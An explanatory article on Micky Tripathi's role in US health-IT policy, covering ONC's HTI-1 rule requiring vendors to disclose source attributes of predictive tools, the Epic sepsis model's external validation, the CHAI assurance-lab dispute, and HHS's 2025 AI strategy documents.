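# Micky Tripathi on AI strategy and algorithm transparency in US health policy

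## Tripathi's office, its powers and his views on health AI

Micky Tripathi is an American health technology specialist who ran federal policy on electronic health records from January 2021 to January 2025. His office, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), is part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). HHS also includes the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, the public insurance programme for people over 65 and some disabled people. In December 2023 ONC issued HTI-1, a rule that made vendors of health record software disclose how their predictive tools work. HHS published a department-wide AI strategy in January 2025, days before the Biden administration ended. In December 2025, under the Trump administration, ONC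 proposed HTI-5, which would remove HTI-1's disclosure requirements.

Before taking the job, Tripathi worked on health data exchange, which lets one hospital's computers read records sent by another's. He holds a doctorate in political science from MIT and worked as an analyst in the Office of the Secretary of Defense. He later became founding chief executive of the Indiana Health Information Exchange and ran the Massachusetts eHealth Collaborative, a non-profit adviser on health records, according to *Micki Tripathi*, a profile on the site govCDOiq. His last employer before returning to government was the data company Arcadia. He also managed the Argonaut Project, an industry effort to spread a common format for health data, according to the Milken Institute's *Micky Tripathi*. By late May 2024, HHS had made him acting chief AI officer as well as national coordinator, and he was already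 co-chair of its AI Task Force, Alder reported in *HHS names acting chief AI officer as it searches for permanent official*. In April 2025, STAT News' *Mayo Clinic taps former Biden administration official* reported that Mayo Clinic, the Minnesota-based hospital system, had hired him. Mayo Clinic's *From big ideas to better care* gave his title in 2026 as chief AI implementation officer.

### How ONC reaches hospitals

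ONC cannot order a hospital to buy particular software. Its influence comes from a chain of incentives, most of which Congress built in 2009.

President George W. Bush created the office by executive order in 2004, and the 2009 law put it into statute. The U.S. Code directs the national coordinator to keep or recognise a programme for the "voluntary certification" of health software against certification criteria, which list the capabilities or duties a product must meet. Most vendors still need certification because their customers need certified products. The 2009 law also cut Medicare payments to hospitals that do not make "meaningful use" of certified records, according to CMS's *2019 Medicare Electronic Health Record (EHR) Incentive Program Payment Adjustment Fact Sheet* (2018).

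Under the terms that CMS (2025) published, a hospital that fails the test loses three quarters of that year's increase in its Medicare inpatient rate. If the increase were 3%, the hospital would get 0.75%, and would lose $2.25 million on $100 million of such payments. Critical access hospitals, the small and mostly rural ones that Medicare pays according to their costs, drop from 101% of reasonable costs to 100% if they fail. The 2026 programme guide from CMS (2026) still requires certified software.

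When ONC adds a duty to a criterion that hospital software must satisfy, the vendor complies to keep its certificate and the hospital keeps the certified product to protect its Medicare income, so ONC doesn't have to write to the hospital. On 13 December 2023, the day it released HTI-1, HHS (2023) said that certified software supported care at more than 96% of hospitals and by 78% of office-based physicians. Tripathi gave Congress similar figures the same day, 97% and almost 80%.

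The certification requirements apply only to the software vendor. Under conditions Congress added in 2016, the "developer or entity" behind the software must not obstruct the exchange of records, for example, and must test its product in real settings. The certification provisions don't specify which risk score a doctor should use or when a hospital should switch one off.

ONC does not approve individual algorithms. The FDA does that for software that counts as a medical device, and by December 2023 it had authorised more than 690 AI-enabled devices. FDA reviewers look at a particular product and the evidence for it, while ONC certification establishes that a record system meets the criteria. A predictive tool in certified software could therefore come with all the information ONC requires and still predict badly.

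### The July 2024 reorganisation

Tripathi's responsibilities grew on 25 July 2024, when HHS announced that technology, data and AI policy would move into his office. The notice in the Federal Register (2024) transferred the chief AI officer and the chief data officer from the department's administrative arm, placed both under a recreated chief technology officer, and gave Tripathi a second title, assistant secretary for technology policy. In *ONC's Next Chapter*, an ONC blog post that day, he wrote that the office had long played "an informal role" in these areas across HHS and that the move made the role formal.

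The reorganisation gave Tripathi more say within HHS but did not change ONC's power over vendors. Wicklund (2024), in *HHS Reorganizes ONC to Highlight AI, Cybersecurity Governance*, listed the chief AI officer's duties: set AI policy for HHS, govern the department's own uses of AI, coordinate its approach to the health sector, and handle AI hiring and training. According to GovCIO's *Micky Tripathi*, he told a Health IT Summit in Maryland some time after the reorganisation that only three people at HHS had been working on AI beforehand, two of them recent arrivals, and called the work "already an underfunded activity".

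The arrangement lasted twenty months. On 31 March 2026, HHS returned the three technology posts to its chief information officer and restored ONC's old name, but left ONC to lead coordination on AI in clinical care (HHS, 2026).

### What he said about risk and adoption

Tripathi set out his position at most length on 13 December 2023, before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. His written testimony, *Statement of Micky Tripathi* (2023), is mostly an inventory of HHS activities and plans, and reads as agency text. His oral testimony, which he posted on the ONC blog the following week as *Leveraging Agency Expertise to Foster American AI Leadership and Innovation*, is shorter and more personal. It is therefore better evidence of what he thinks, though he was still speaking for the department.

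The written statement lists several specific risks. A model trained on one population can fail on another with a different mix of ages, sexes or races. A model that works when installed can become less accurate as patients change, or as staff change how they behave and record data. One flawed model may also affect the care of millions. In one case the statement cites, a model for managing population health turned out to have an unintended racial bias, and its developers had to release it again. The statement also lists the "black box" problem, in which users of a tool do not know what went into it or how well it performs.

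Disclosure could plausibly remedy some of these problems. A hospital that knows which patients a model was trained on can ask whether its own patients are similar. Decay is harder to address, because a hospital cannot tell from a vendor's description that a tool has started to fail in a particular emergency department, so someone there has to watch for it.

In the oral testimony Tripathi called himself and his colleagues "AI optimists" and said that their approach to AI in health care should be "don't trust without verifying". He also argued, as he did in much of what he said later, that rules can speed adoption. Providers had told ONC that worry about black boxes was holding them back, and HTI-1, with what he called a "nutrition label" for models, was "designed to spur adoption" by giving them grounds for confidence. This was a testable prediction, but he cited no measurement of the effect.

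He applied the same reasoning to HHS's own staff. About a week after the July 2024 reorganisation, he told the government technology news site FedScoop that he wanted policies in place so that employees would not "shy away from" AI tools for fear of breaking a rule (*Staffing, AI policy top of mind for HHS's new technology-focused assistant secretary*). At the Maryland summit, he gave the example of generative AI in peer review, where he wanted any National Institutes of Health policy to match the rest of the department's. He expected AI mainly to save staff and doctors time. AI is "just a way of compressing that administrative time", he said at another event while he was acting chief AI officer, which GovCIO covered in *How Agencies Are Tackling AI for Health Care*. He added that he had seen a survey in which "something like 60 to 70%" of doctors used foundation models, which are large general-purpose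 AI models, to check for drug interactions. He did not name the survey, so the figure is anecdotal.

Tripathi did not list what government should leave alone, but the texts consistently suggest that it should set shared formats and minimum disclosure, while vendors decide what to build and hospitals and clinicians decide what to trust. In the July 2024 blog post, he described certification as a way to "help motivate the market" to build systems on open standards, and he credited it with giving a fragmented health system a common digital foundation. The written testimony describes a baseline of information that would let users judge a model's quality.

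"Don't trust without verifying" requires someone to verify, but neither ONC nor most users could test models. For about a year, the leading candidate to do this testing was a network of private laboratories.

### Assurance laboratories and the Coalition for Health AI

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group formed in 2021, writes voluntary standards for AI in medicine. Its founding partners included Google, Microsoft, Stanford Medicine and Mayo Clinic. In late 2023 its leaders proposed a national network of "assurance labs", independent testers that would check algorithms against agreed standards before hospitals used them. When CHAI (2024) named its first board in March 2024, the chair was John Halamka of Mayo Clinic, which later employed Tripathi. Tripathi and Troy Tazbaz, who directed digital health at the FDA, joined as non-voting federal liaisons.

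How far Tripathi personally backed the laboratories is unclear. The December 2023 written statement committed HHS only to "evaluate the need for development of an assurance lab project". A year later, the Politico newsletter *GOP's AI vibe shift* (Leonard, Payne and Schumaker, 2024) reported that he had "signaled support" for CHAI's plan. Others at HHS were less guarded. Andrea Palm, the deputy secretary, announced in September 2024 that the administration would launch a national network of such laboratories. Fierce Healthcare's 2026 account, *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*, reports that CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, said at the time that he had no knowledge of what the announcement meant.

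House Republicans objected early. At a hearing in May 2024, Representative Mariannette Miller-Meeks said such groups showed "clear signs of attempt at regulatory capture", according to a later Gizmodo article. She meant that the largest companies would end up shaping the rules for everyone. On 18 June, Republican lawmakers sent the FDA a similar complaint about CHAI. Both officials left the board in early July.

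Tripathi explained his resignation in an email to the trade publication Fierce Healthcare on 8 July 2024. He wrote that he now worked across every HHS agency as chief AI officer, which "puts me into situations that could present conflicts", and that his departure was no reflection on CHAI or its mission. Healthcare Dive noted that the resignations came shortly after the Republican letter, and Wicklund took them as a sign that the government might be distancing itself from industry. The dates are inconclusive. HHS had given him the AI post by late May, before the June letter, which fits his explanation, but he stayed on the board for more than a month after the appointment.

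Late in 2024, after Tripathi had left CHAI's board, Miller-Meeks and three other House Republicans, Dan Crenshaw, Brett Guthrie and Jay Obernolte, wrote to him. They asked HHS to abandon any plan for government-run laboratories and to "walk back support" for CHAI's version. They questioned ONC's legal authority in the area and objected to fee-charging laboratories made up of companies that compete with the firms they would test, as Fox reported in *Republicans want changes from HHS on AI assurance labs*. They also raised his former board seat and asked why giving CHAI control over "market entry" would not be a significant conflict of interest. The letter contained eleven questions, with answers due by 20 December. Tripathi's office told Fox that it could not comment, and HHS did not respond to Politico.

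CHAI co-founder Michael Pencina had defended the group that summer, telling Fierce Healthcare that large technology companies held one of the board's seven votes and that both officials had obtained government clearance to serve. The group also said that its laboratories would not be part of any government regulatory process.

The lawmakers' charge about market entry went well beyond Tripathi's testimony. Their worry about competitors was better founded, and CHAI's members shared it. When about 80 members met in Las Vegas in October 2024, they were still asking how laboratories would disclose conflicts of interest and who would pay for testing.

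The laboratories never opened as a national network. Anderson told Fierce Healthcare that the idea collapsed near the start of President Trump's second term, after hospitals made clear that they cared more about monitoring the tools they already used than about testing tools before buying them. He now considers the idea a misstep. Political criticism of CHAI continued after the plan ended. In October 2025, the new HHS deputy secretary, Jim O'Neill, and the FDA commissioner, Marty Makary, wrote in the Washington Examiner that CHAI had acted as a "quasi-regulatory" body, and criticized it for having Biden appointees on its board.

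### Since leaving office

Tripathi previously wrote rules for other organizations' software, and at Mayo he supervises the hospital system's own. His job covers the adoption, oversight and continuing monitoring of AI, according to The Conference Board's *Micky Tripathi*. He gave his first interview in the post to The Minnesota Star Tribune for *Inside Mayo Clinic’s push to become health care’s AI powerhouse*, published on 7 August 2025, when Mayo had developed nearly 100 algorithms. The newspaper wrote that he would have to navigate the rules he had instituted, which is slightly imprecise because HTI-1 bound record vendors such as Epic, whose software Mayo uses, and not customers such as Mayo.

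Tripathi's tone stayed fairly similar after he moved to Mayo. He said there are "always fears that we all ought to have" about technology that nobody manages properly. Mayo, he said, does not constrain developers early on, but adds guardrails as a tool nears completion and vets every algorithm it builds for security and privacy before deployment. He most emphasized the last step, getting tools to the clinicians who treat patients, without which "it doesn't matter". He also said he believed that one Mayo tool, which extracts text from patients' outside records, had probably saved lives by finding buried details such as allergies, but he gave no figures. On a podcast recorded at the HLTH 2025 conference, he discussed poor data, the difficulty of fitting tools into clinical work, and gaps in privacy protection, according to the summary of Nemours Children's Health's *Exploring Mayo Clinic's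 AI Evolution with Micky Tripathi, PhD, MPP*.

Mayo can do its own verification, but few hospitals have the money for it. Anderson recalled a conversation in early 2025 with one of the country's best-resourced hospitals, which was already spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. A small hospital that buys a similar tool depends far more on what the vendor is willing or required to disclose.

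## The HTI-1 rule: what vendors had to disclose about predictive tools

Before HTI-1, many hospitals ran predictive models that they could not inspect, the "black box" problem that Tripathi described to Congress. A well-known example is the model Epic released in 2018 to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

### The sepsis model at Michigan

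Epic's model used a proprietary formula to give each patient a score from 0 to 100, which it recalculated every 15 minutes. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes version 1 as a penalized regression, in effect a weighted sum of items from the patient's record, with fixed weights.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) at the University of Michigan tested the model on their own hospital's patients. They reviewed 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalizations, or 7%. The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, which means it would score a randomly chosen hospitalization with sepsis higher than one without about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Epic had reported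 substantially better performance.

The model also raised many false alarms. At a threshold score of 6, it flagged 6,971 hospitalizations, 18% of the total, but only 843 of these, about one in eight, involved sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 hospitalizations with sepsis. Only 183 of the septic patients it identified had not received timely antibiotics, and these were the patients an alert was most likely to help.

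Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that the company defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which he called "imprecise". The two sides disagreed about what counted as sepsis and when it began, so a hospital needed to know Epic's definition to interpret the company's accuracy figure.

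In outside tests, the AUC of version 1 of Epic's sepsis model ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found that it outperformed the first at all four health systems they studied, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. More than 100 organizations were still using version 1 in August 2025.

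### Which tools the rule covered

ONC proposed HTI-1 in April 2023 and released the final text that December. According to Fox in *ONC inks final health IT certification rule*, the Federal Register published it on 9 January 2024 with an effective date of 8 February, which ONC later moved to 11 March. Vendors had until 31 December 2024 to meet the new certification criterion. ONC allowed more time for nearly every other standard and criterion in the rule, but kept this deadline because the technology was changing quickly and much of the criterion built on an older one. The duties took full effect about three weeks before the Biden administration ended.

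The criterion covered decision support interventions (DSIs), functions in record software that help a user decide something, such as an alert or a risk score. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2024), the final rule, defines a predictive DSI as technology that supports decisions using models that "derive relationships from training data" and then produce a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. The definition applies regardless of how risky the tool is, who built it, or whether its purpose is clinical or administrative.

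The Epic sepsis model clearly qualifies. The SOFA index, which grades organ failure and which doctors use in diagnosing sepsis, probably does not, because experts agreed its scoring rules in advance. ONC gave other examples, using the word "likely" for each. A model that sends patients' messages to the right member of staff counts as predictive if it learned from who answered similar messages before, but not if it follows fixed rules about message types. An equation for estimating kidney function counts because researchers fitted it to patient data. Body mass index does not, because nobody derived its formula from training data. Growth charts don't count either, because they describe how a single measurement varies among children and don't predict one thing from another.

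Large language models can also fall within the definition. They learn by predicting the next word in a text, so their predictions can be checked against the actual word. ONC considered a model that drafts clinical notes a likely predictive DSI because it helps determine what goes into the record. ONC left out models that only find patterns in unlabelled data. Vendors would struggle to report the accuracy of these models because there is no known outcome to compare against.

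### What vendors had to provide

Vendors' main duty was to let users see a tool's "source attributes", which are items of information about it. *Decision support interventions* (2024), ONC's guide to the criterion, lists 31 for predictive tools, up from 14 in the proposed rule. The 31 fall into nine categories and range from the developer's name and the tool's intended patients to its performance in tests and its update schedule. Tools that follow preset rules, such as a reminder taken from a clinical guideline, had a separate list of 13.

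For 11 of the 31 items, vendors could have the software show that the information was not available. Those 11 include all four items on how the tool was tested outside the developer's own data, as well as items on the results of those tests, evidence on patient outcomes, and accuracy and fairness in the hospital's own data.

The software had to show the attributes in "complete and up-to-date plain language descriptions" to a "limited set of identified users". Those users could be a hospital's informatics team, so a nurse who received a sepsis alert might not be able to open the description behind it. The software also had to let those users change entries and add new ones, so a hospital that tested a tool on its own patients could record the result beside the vendor's figures.

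ONC also required certified software to let users comment on an intervention, such as an alert, and to export the comments with the user's action, the date and the location. Several commenters thought this would clutter the screen or reduce alerts to yes-or-no designs. Some asked ONC to limit the requirement to rule-based tools, and it did. Vendors therefore had to let doctors record why they dismissed a guideline reminder, but not why they dismissed a predictive sepsis alert. This seems a poor compromise, since false alarms were one of the main complaints about the Epic model.

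The last duty was intervention risk management. Vendors had to analyse each predictive tool they supplied for risks to validity, reliability, robustness, fairness, intelligibility, safety, security and privacy. They had to reduce the risks they found, set policies for governing the tool and its data, and post a summary of these practices on a public web page. From 1 January 2025, they also had to keep reviewing the attributes and the risk practices, and update them where necessary.

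Enforcement was light. A vendor met the criterion by attesting to its certification body that it complied, and the body checked that the vendor had attested. Vendors also had to submit plans and results for testing their products in real settings, but this did not amount to an outsider checking whether a stated AUC was right.

### Supplied tools and tools from elsewhere

ONC's proposal covered any predictive tool that certified software "enabled or interfaced with". This would have made record vendors responsible for models that their customers had bought from other companies or built themselves. The final rule required vendors to fill in attributes and manage risks only for tools they supplied as part of their certified products. ONC said a tool could count as supplied even if another company had developed it, so a vendor could not avoid these duties by licensing a model instead of building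 one.

Suppose a hospital bought a sepsis model from a start-up and connected it to its Epic records. Epic's software would need fields where the hospital could record the model's attributes, but Epic would not have to fill them in. The start-up would not have to either, unless it had certified software of its own. The hospital would have to get the information through its contract with the start-up.

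### A card for the sepsis model

Officials often called a tool's set of attributes its "model card". Version 1 of the sepsis model came out years before HTI-1, so the card below is a reconstruction of what a hospital might have learned from the 31 attributes around the time of the Michigan study. The number of attributes in each category is in brackets.

| Category | Probable entry | Would it have exposed the weakness? |
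|---|---|---|
| Details and output (4) | Developer: Epic. A sepsis risk score from 0 to 100 | Perhaps, if Epic explained that "sepsis" meant billing codes |
| Purpose (4) | To warn clinicians about hospital patients at risk of sepsis | No |
| Cautioned uses (2) | Limits and risks known to Epic | Only if Epic already knew of the weakness |
| Development and inputs (4) | Who was in the training data; whether the model used age, sex, race and similar data | Partly: a hospital could compare the training patients with its own |
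| Fairness process (2) | Epic's approach to reducing bias | No |
| External validation process (4) | A description of the Michigan test, or "not available" | Only alongside the results |
| Performance (5) | Epic's own accuracy figure; an AUC of 0.63 from Michigan, or "not available" | Epic's figure: no. Michigan's: yes |
| Maintenance (4) | How Epic monitored accuracy; local accuracy, or "not available" | Yes, if the hospital had measured it |
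| Updates (2) | How often Epic revised the model, or "not available" | No |

A vendor could mark the entries most likely to reveal the problem as "not available". Before outside researchers tested the model, Epic could honestly have filled in the card with its own favourable figure and several such notices. The notices would still have been useful, because a buyer who saw that nobody had checked the model independently would have had good reason to test it locally before relying on it. Once the Michigan results were out, the duty to keep attributes up to date would arguably have obliged Epic to add them. But outside AUCs ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, so how well the model appeared to perform would have depended heavily on which studies Epic chose to cite.

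The card also omits one likely cause of the problem. Wong and colleagues suggest in their 2026 study that version 1 may have done poorly partly because it used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a score that rises after the order can look accurate in a retrospective test while giving the doctor no new information. The attributes required vendors to state whether a model used demographic data, social circumstances and health assessments, but not whether it used medication orders. Epic could therefore have completed every required entry without mentioning antibiotics.

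Local results matter even for a better model. To catch 60% of sepsis cases with version 2, Michigan would have needed an alert threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia one of 37, even though Epic had tuned the model to each site's past patients. A third hospital could not choose its threshold from any single figure on a vendor's card.

### Disclosure without a threshold

ONC set no minimum for accuracy or fairness, so a vendor could disclose an AUC of 0.63 and keep its certificate. The disclosures were meant to let users judge whether a tool was fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe, which ONC shortened to FAVES.

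ONC gave two main reasons for stopping there. Industry and academic groups were still developing ways to measure these qualities and had not reached consensus, so ONC thought prescribing particular measures or thresholds would be "premature". It also wanted to avoid holding back young technologies with "enormous potential benefit".

The economic argument is that better-informed buyers put pressure on sellers. A hospital choosing between two sepsis tools should prefer the one with good results from several outside hospitals, and a vendor that keeps losing sales over blank entries should start paying for independent tests. This could work without a regulator deciding how accurate a tool must be, but only if buyers read the cards and can act on them. A hospital is unlikely to replace its record system because of one risk score, although it can switch the score off. Buyers also need figures they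 can compare. ONC required vendors to report validity without specifying how to measure it, so one vendor could test against billing codes and another against clinical signs, and the worse tool might have the better figure.

Tripathi's "nutrition label" comparison, in his December 2023 testimony to Congress, fits this approach because a food label lists how much sugar is in a product but leaves shoppers free to buy it. His statement in HHS's announcement of the final rule was more general. He said that ONC was working to "ensure that digital information and tools are being appropriately used", and called the public response to the proposal "tremendous". He did not explain in either statement why he preferred disclosure to a minimum standard. The fullest defence of that choice is in the rule itself.

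### Objections and ONC's replies

Commenters mostly supported the proposal's aims but disagreed about the details. The most common complaint was that the definition was too broad. Many wanted ONC to limit it to clinical decisions, and some to high-risk tools. ONC refused, reasoning that an algorithm that schedules appointments or allocates supplies can also affect a patient's care, and that separate rules for different purposes and risk levels would be complicated. It tightened the wording slightly, but its much larger concession was to limit the main duties to tools that vendors supplied. This also addressed most of the concern that the rule would cover developers of general-purpose language models such as ChatGPT, who would have no duties unless they also sold certified record software.

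A minority argued that ONC was acting too early or beyond its legal powers. Some doubted that it could regulate uncertified software that merely connected to a certified product, but the narrower scope removed much of that difficulty. ONC replied to the broader objections that Congress had included decision support in its definition of a qualified electronic health record, and that certification had covered decision support since 2010.

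Other commenters worried about overlap with the FDA and asked ONC to exempt tools that the FDA had already authorized as medical devices. ONC declined, saying that it had consulted the FDA on the definition and that a manufacturer could use much of the same information to satisfy both agencies. This is a reasonable answer to the concern about paperwork. The exemption would also have left doctors with less information in their record system about FDA-authorized tools than about unregulated ones.

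Trade secrets were a more awkward issue for vendors with proprietary formulas, such as Epic. The final list consists of descriptions and test results, and a vendor can complete it without handing over source code, model weights or a full list of inputs. ONC also dropped a proposal to require detailed risk management documentation. These limits protect vendors' secrets but leave users with less information, since a full list of inputs would have included the antibiotics.

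Commenters also raised concerns about the burden on developers, which would be greatest for small vendors with few staff to write and maintain the documentation. The criterion has no exemption for small companies. However, ONC stressed that certification did not require a vendor to develop or support any particular tool. A small vendor that supplied no predictive models would have none to describe, but it would still have to build the functions for displaying and editing attributes.

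Some critics thought the proposal was too weak and wanted ONC to make developers validate their tools for all patient populations. One complained that the proposal did not require testing for equity. ONC pointed to the attributes on validity and fairness, which require vendors to report how their tools performed on test data from the same source as the training data, but vendors could still leave results for patients elsewhere as "not available".

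ONC confirmed that the criterion did not require users to review source attributes, although it noted that some users already had duties under civil rights law to avoid discrimination. A hospital could protect its Medicare payments by installing certified software, then run the sepsis model for years without reviewing its source attributes.

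## The HHS AI strategic plan of January 2025

HTI-1 applied only to vendors of certified health record software. In January 2025 HHS published a much broader plan for AI across the whole department and the sectors it funds, insures or regulates, from drug discovery to social services. Unlike the rule, the plan had no legal force of its own.

### Origins and timing

The plan originated in *Executive Order 14110*, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. According to GovCIO Media's *AI Executive Order Directs Health Agencies to Address Safety Concerns*, the order allowed 90 days to set up an HHS AI Task Force, which then had a year to plan for the responsible use of AI in health. On that timetable, the plan was due by 28 January 2025 at the latest, eight days after the next president took office.

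Tripathi, who co-chaired the task force, described the plan on 8 October 2024 at a Washington conference held by the chipmaker NVIDIA. He said it would follow the "value chain of life sciences and healthcare", from laboratory research through product approval to treatment and insurance, according to MeriTalk's *HHS Updating AI Strategic Plan, Release Set for January*. FedScoop's *HHS developing new AI strategic plan* reports that he also said medical developers increasingly wanted "guardrails", but that in many areas HHS would deliberately stand back and "let the market" carry on. The finished plan's introduction doesn't name any of these areas.

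HHS released the plan on 10 January 2025, ten days before the change of administration, as DLA Piper's *HHS releases AI Strategic Plan* (2025) notes. Rosenstein's *HHS Releases Strategic Plan for Use of AI in Health Care* credits the release to the assistant secretary for technology, which was Tripathi's post. But Andrea Palm, the deputy secretary, wrote the opening letter, and staff from across HHS drafted the chapters. The plan is therefore better evidence of the policy Tripathi helped coordinate than of his own opinions.

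### Goals and coverage

HHS's *Strategic Plan for the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is more than 190 pages long. Its four goals are to speed up innovation and adoption, promote trustworthy and ethical use, widen access to AI, and train workers to use it. It covers seven areas: medical research, medical products, health care delivery, human services (such as support for poor families and disabled people), public health, cybersecurity, and HHS's internal operations.

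Each of the five main chapters lists possible uses of AI and their risks, then what HHS had already done, then its "near-term" and "long-term" priorities. In the chapters on research and health care delivery, HHS gave no dates for either category. It also listed most priorities under its own name and described each agency's role elsewhere, so it is often unclear which agency was responsible for which priority.

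Proposals in the cybersecurity chapter would have extended ONC certification to other products, including laboratory and telemedicine systems. HHS also wanted stronger security criteria for certified software. The chapter on internal operations reported 271 current or planned uses of AI within HHS in 2024, up from the 163 that Tripathi had given for 2023.

### Health care delivery

HHS expected AI to speed up diagnosis, reduce paperwork and lower costs. One of its examples was a health system that predicted sepsis with an algorithm combining patients' records with their blood pressure and heart rate. HHS listed two risks for this and similar tools. A treatment recommendation might rely too heavily on test data and too little on what patients report, and a tool might overlook individual circumstances such as communication barriers. Both concerns are reasonable, but HHS did not list the basic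 inaccuracy that the Michigan researchers had found in Epic's model.

The plan's most relevant action, a near-term priority, was to agree with industry on standard metrics for HTI-1's source attributes. This would have made vendors' accuracy figures easier to compare. HHS did not assign the work to an agency, though ONC would presumably have done it.

Another near-term priority for HHS was to explore incentives for independent audits of the hospitals and insurers that use AI, carried out by certified bodies "free from conflict of interest". HHS expected to need a "public/private approach to quality assurance" and said it might consider new rules to support one. This resembles the assurance laboratories that House Republicans had recently asked Tripathi to abandon. HHS evidently had not given up the idea, and it listed CHAI's work among the relevant industry efforts.

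Some jobs had a clearer owner:

- **Bias.** AI can pick out patients who need extra care, but HHS cited an algorithm that selected fewer minority patients even though they were sicker. A civil rights rule already required organizations that receive HHS money to look for and reduce discrimination from such tools, starting on 1 May 2025. The HHS Office for Civil Rights enforces it. HHS's near-term priority was to step up enforcement of existing law.
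- **Patient safety.** The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), which funds research on the quality of care, had a programme to collect reports of harm involving AI. HHS planned to encourage more reports in the near term, and in the long term to make a national database the central record of such incidents.
- **Payment.** Providers hesitate to buy tools that insurers may not pay for. By May 2024 CMS had created separate payments for at least eight AI-enabled devices, less than 5% of those the FDA had authorized. In the near term HHS would tell developers what evidence they needed to win coverage.

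HHS also noted that if hospitals buy AI to increase their billing and insurers buy AI to contest the bills, both sides spend more and patients may suffer. The chapter's section on payment has no specific solution to this.

### Medical research

AI can now predict the structure of many proteins, which used to require slow laboratory work with crystals, and it can design new molecules. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), which funds high-risk projects, was already supporting work that used generative AI to search for new antibiotics.

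The same methods create a biosecurity risk. HHS warned that someone could use them to design, deliberately or accidentally, a new toxin or pathogen that existing safeguards might miss. Companies that make synthetic DNA compare orders against known dangerous sequences, so a sufficiently new sequence might not match. Under a White House framework that followed from Biden's order, federally funded life scientists had to buy synthetic genetic material only from companies that screen their orders. To close the remaining gap, HHS's near-term priorities were to keep monitoring for misuse and to "consider vetting" predictive methods for screening. It named no agency for either task, which is a thin response to what was probably the most serious danger in the chapter.

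HHS had more measures to address bias. A model trained on unrepresentative data may identify drug targets that matter only for some groups of patients, and the mistake can carry into clinical trials. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) was already funding well-documented datasets through its Bridge2AI programme, and HHS planned common standards for research data in the near term. In the long term, it planned to work with industry on a "research model card" covering a model's purpose, inputs, outputs, external validation and maintenance. The card's contents resemble HTI-1's source attributes, but HHS did not propose requiring researchers to use the card.

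HHS warned that a model can reveal its training data, and that combining anonymous datasets can make people identifiable again. Its near-term priorities included guidelines for training models on patient and genetic data. It also discussed "hijacking", in which an attacker takes over a system or corrupts its training data.

### Generative AI

HHS discussed generative AI alongside older predictive models rather than in a separate chapter. It described uses such as software that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes, chatbots that explain a diagnosis, and help with writing applications to the FDA. The main risk it named was "confabulation", where a model invents part of a patient's history and a doctor acts on it. HHS recommended human review and methods for detecting false output. It also acknowledged that doctors did not know who would be liable for a chatbot's mistake, and promised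 guidelines. Tripathi's office was testing whether generative AI could summarize public comments on proposed rules.

HHS called AI agents, which carry out multistep tasks with some independence, "currently nascent". That description was soon out of date, since the FDA announced an agent platform for all its employees on 1 December 2025 (Crossan, 2025, *HHS Releases Strategy Positioning Artificial Intelligence as the Core of Health Innovation*).

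### Commitments, legal force and money

HHS made its firmest promises about its own operations. The plan says the chief AI officer's office "will" monitor the department's AI systems, offer basic AI training to all staff and help set up pilots. A governance board of senior officials, which first met in May 2024, would track progress on the plan.

HHS mostly promised the health sector guidance on privacy law, liability, coverage and the testing of new tools. It was much more tentative about imposing new duties. It would "explore" using Medicare and other programmes to require or encourage hospitals and insurers to set up internal AI committees, possibly with audits for those that fell short. Fierce Healthcare's *HHS' new AI strategic plan promises increased guidance and funding* correctly reported this as something HHS "may" do. HHS said only that it "expects" everyone else to use AI ethically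 and responsibly.

The plan opens with a disclaimer that it does not change or interpret any legal requirement and gives the public no rights or obligations. The American Hospital Association (2025) told its members that there was "no immediate regulatory impact". The plan was also vague about funding. Palm wrote that HHS would use "available resources and levers", and many of the research priorities begin with the words "explore resourcing". Tripathi had already described AI work at HHS as underfunded. A new administration could drop the strategic plan by not carrying it out, whereas undoing HTI-1 would require formal rulemaking.

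### The change of federal policy

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It directed officials to identify actions taken under Biden's order that hindered this policy and to "suspend, revise, or rescind" them (text published by CounselStack). The Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that the new order did not explicitly mention health.

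In a February 2025 request for public comment, the federal government said Biden's order had "hampered the private sector's ability to innovate" through burdensome requirements. This criticism doesn't fit the HHS plan very well, since the plan required nothing of the private sector. Critics could fairly reply that the committees and audits HHS wanted to explore might have become requirements later.

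In July the White House published an AI Action Plan that described health care as "especially slow to adopt" AI, partly because of complex regulation, and called for a "try-first" culture, according to *White House unveils AI strategy with healthcare focus* in Becker's Hospital Review. Tripathi had also wanted faster adoption, but he saw rules as a way to achieve it.

### The December 2025 strategy

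HHS released its own new document on 4 December 2025, under Clark Minor, the department's chief information officer and acting chief AI officer. HHS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy* is 21 pages long and has five "pillars":

1. governance and risk management
2. shared computing and data infrastructure
3. staff training and less paperwork
4. reproducible research
5. modernized care and public health

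Jim O'Neill, the deputy secretary, called the strategy "version 1.0". It never mentions the January plan but repeats some of the plan's wording, including a line about the divisions' "complementary and interdependent responsibilities".

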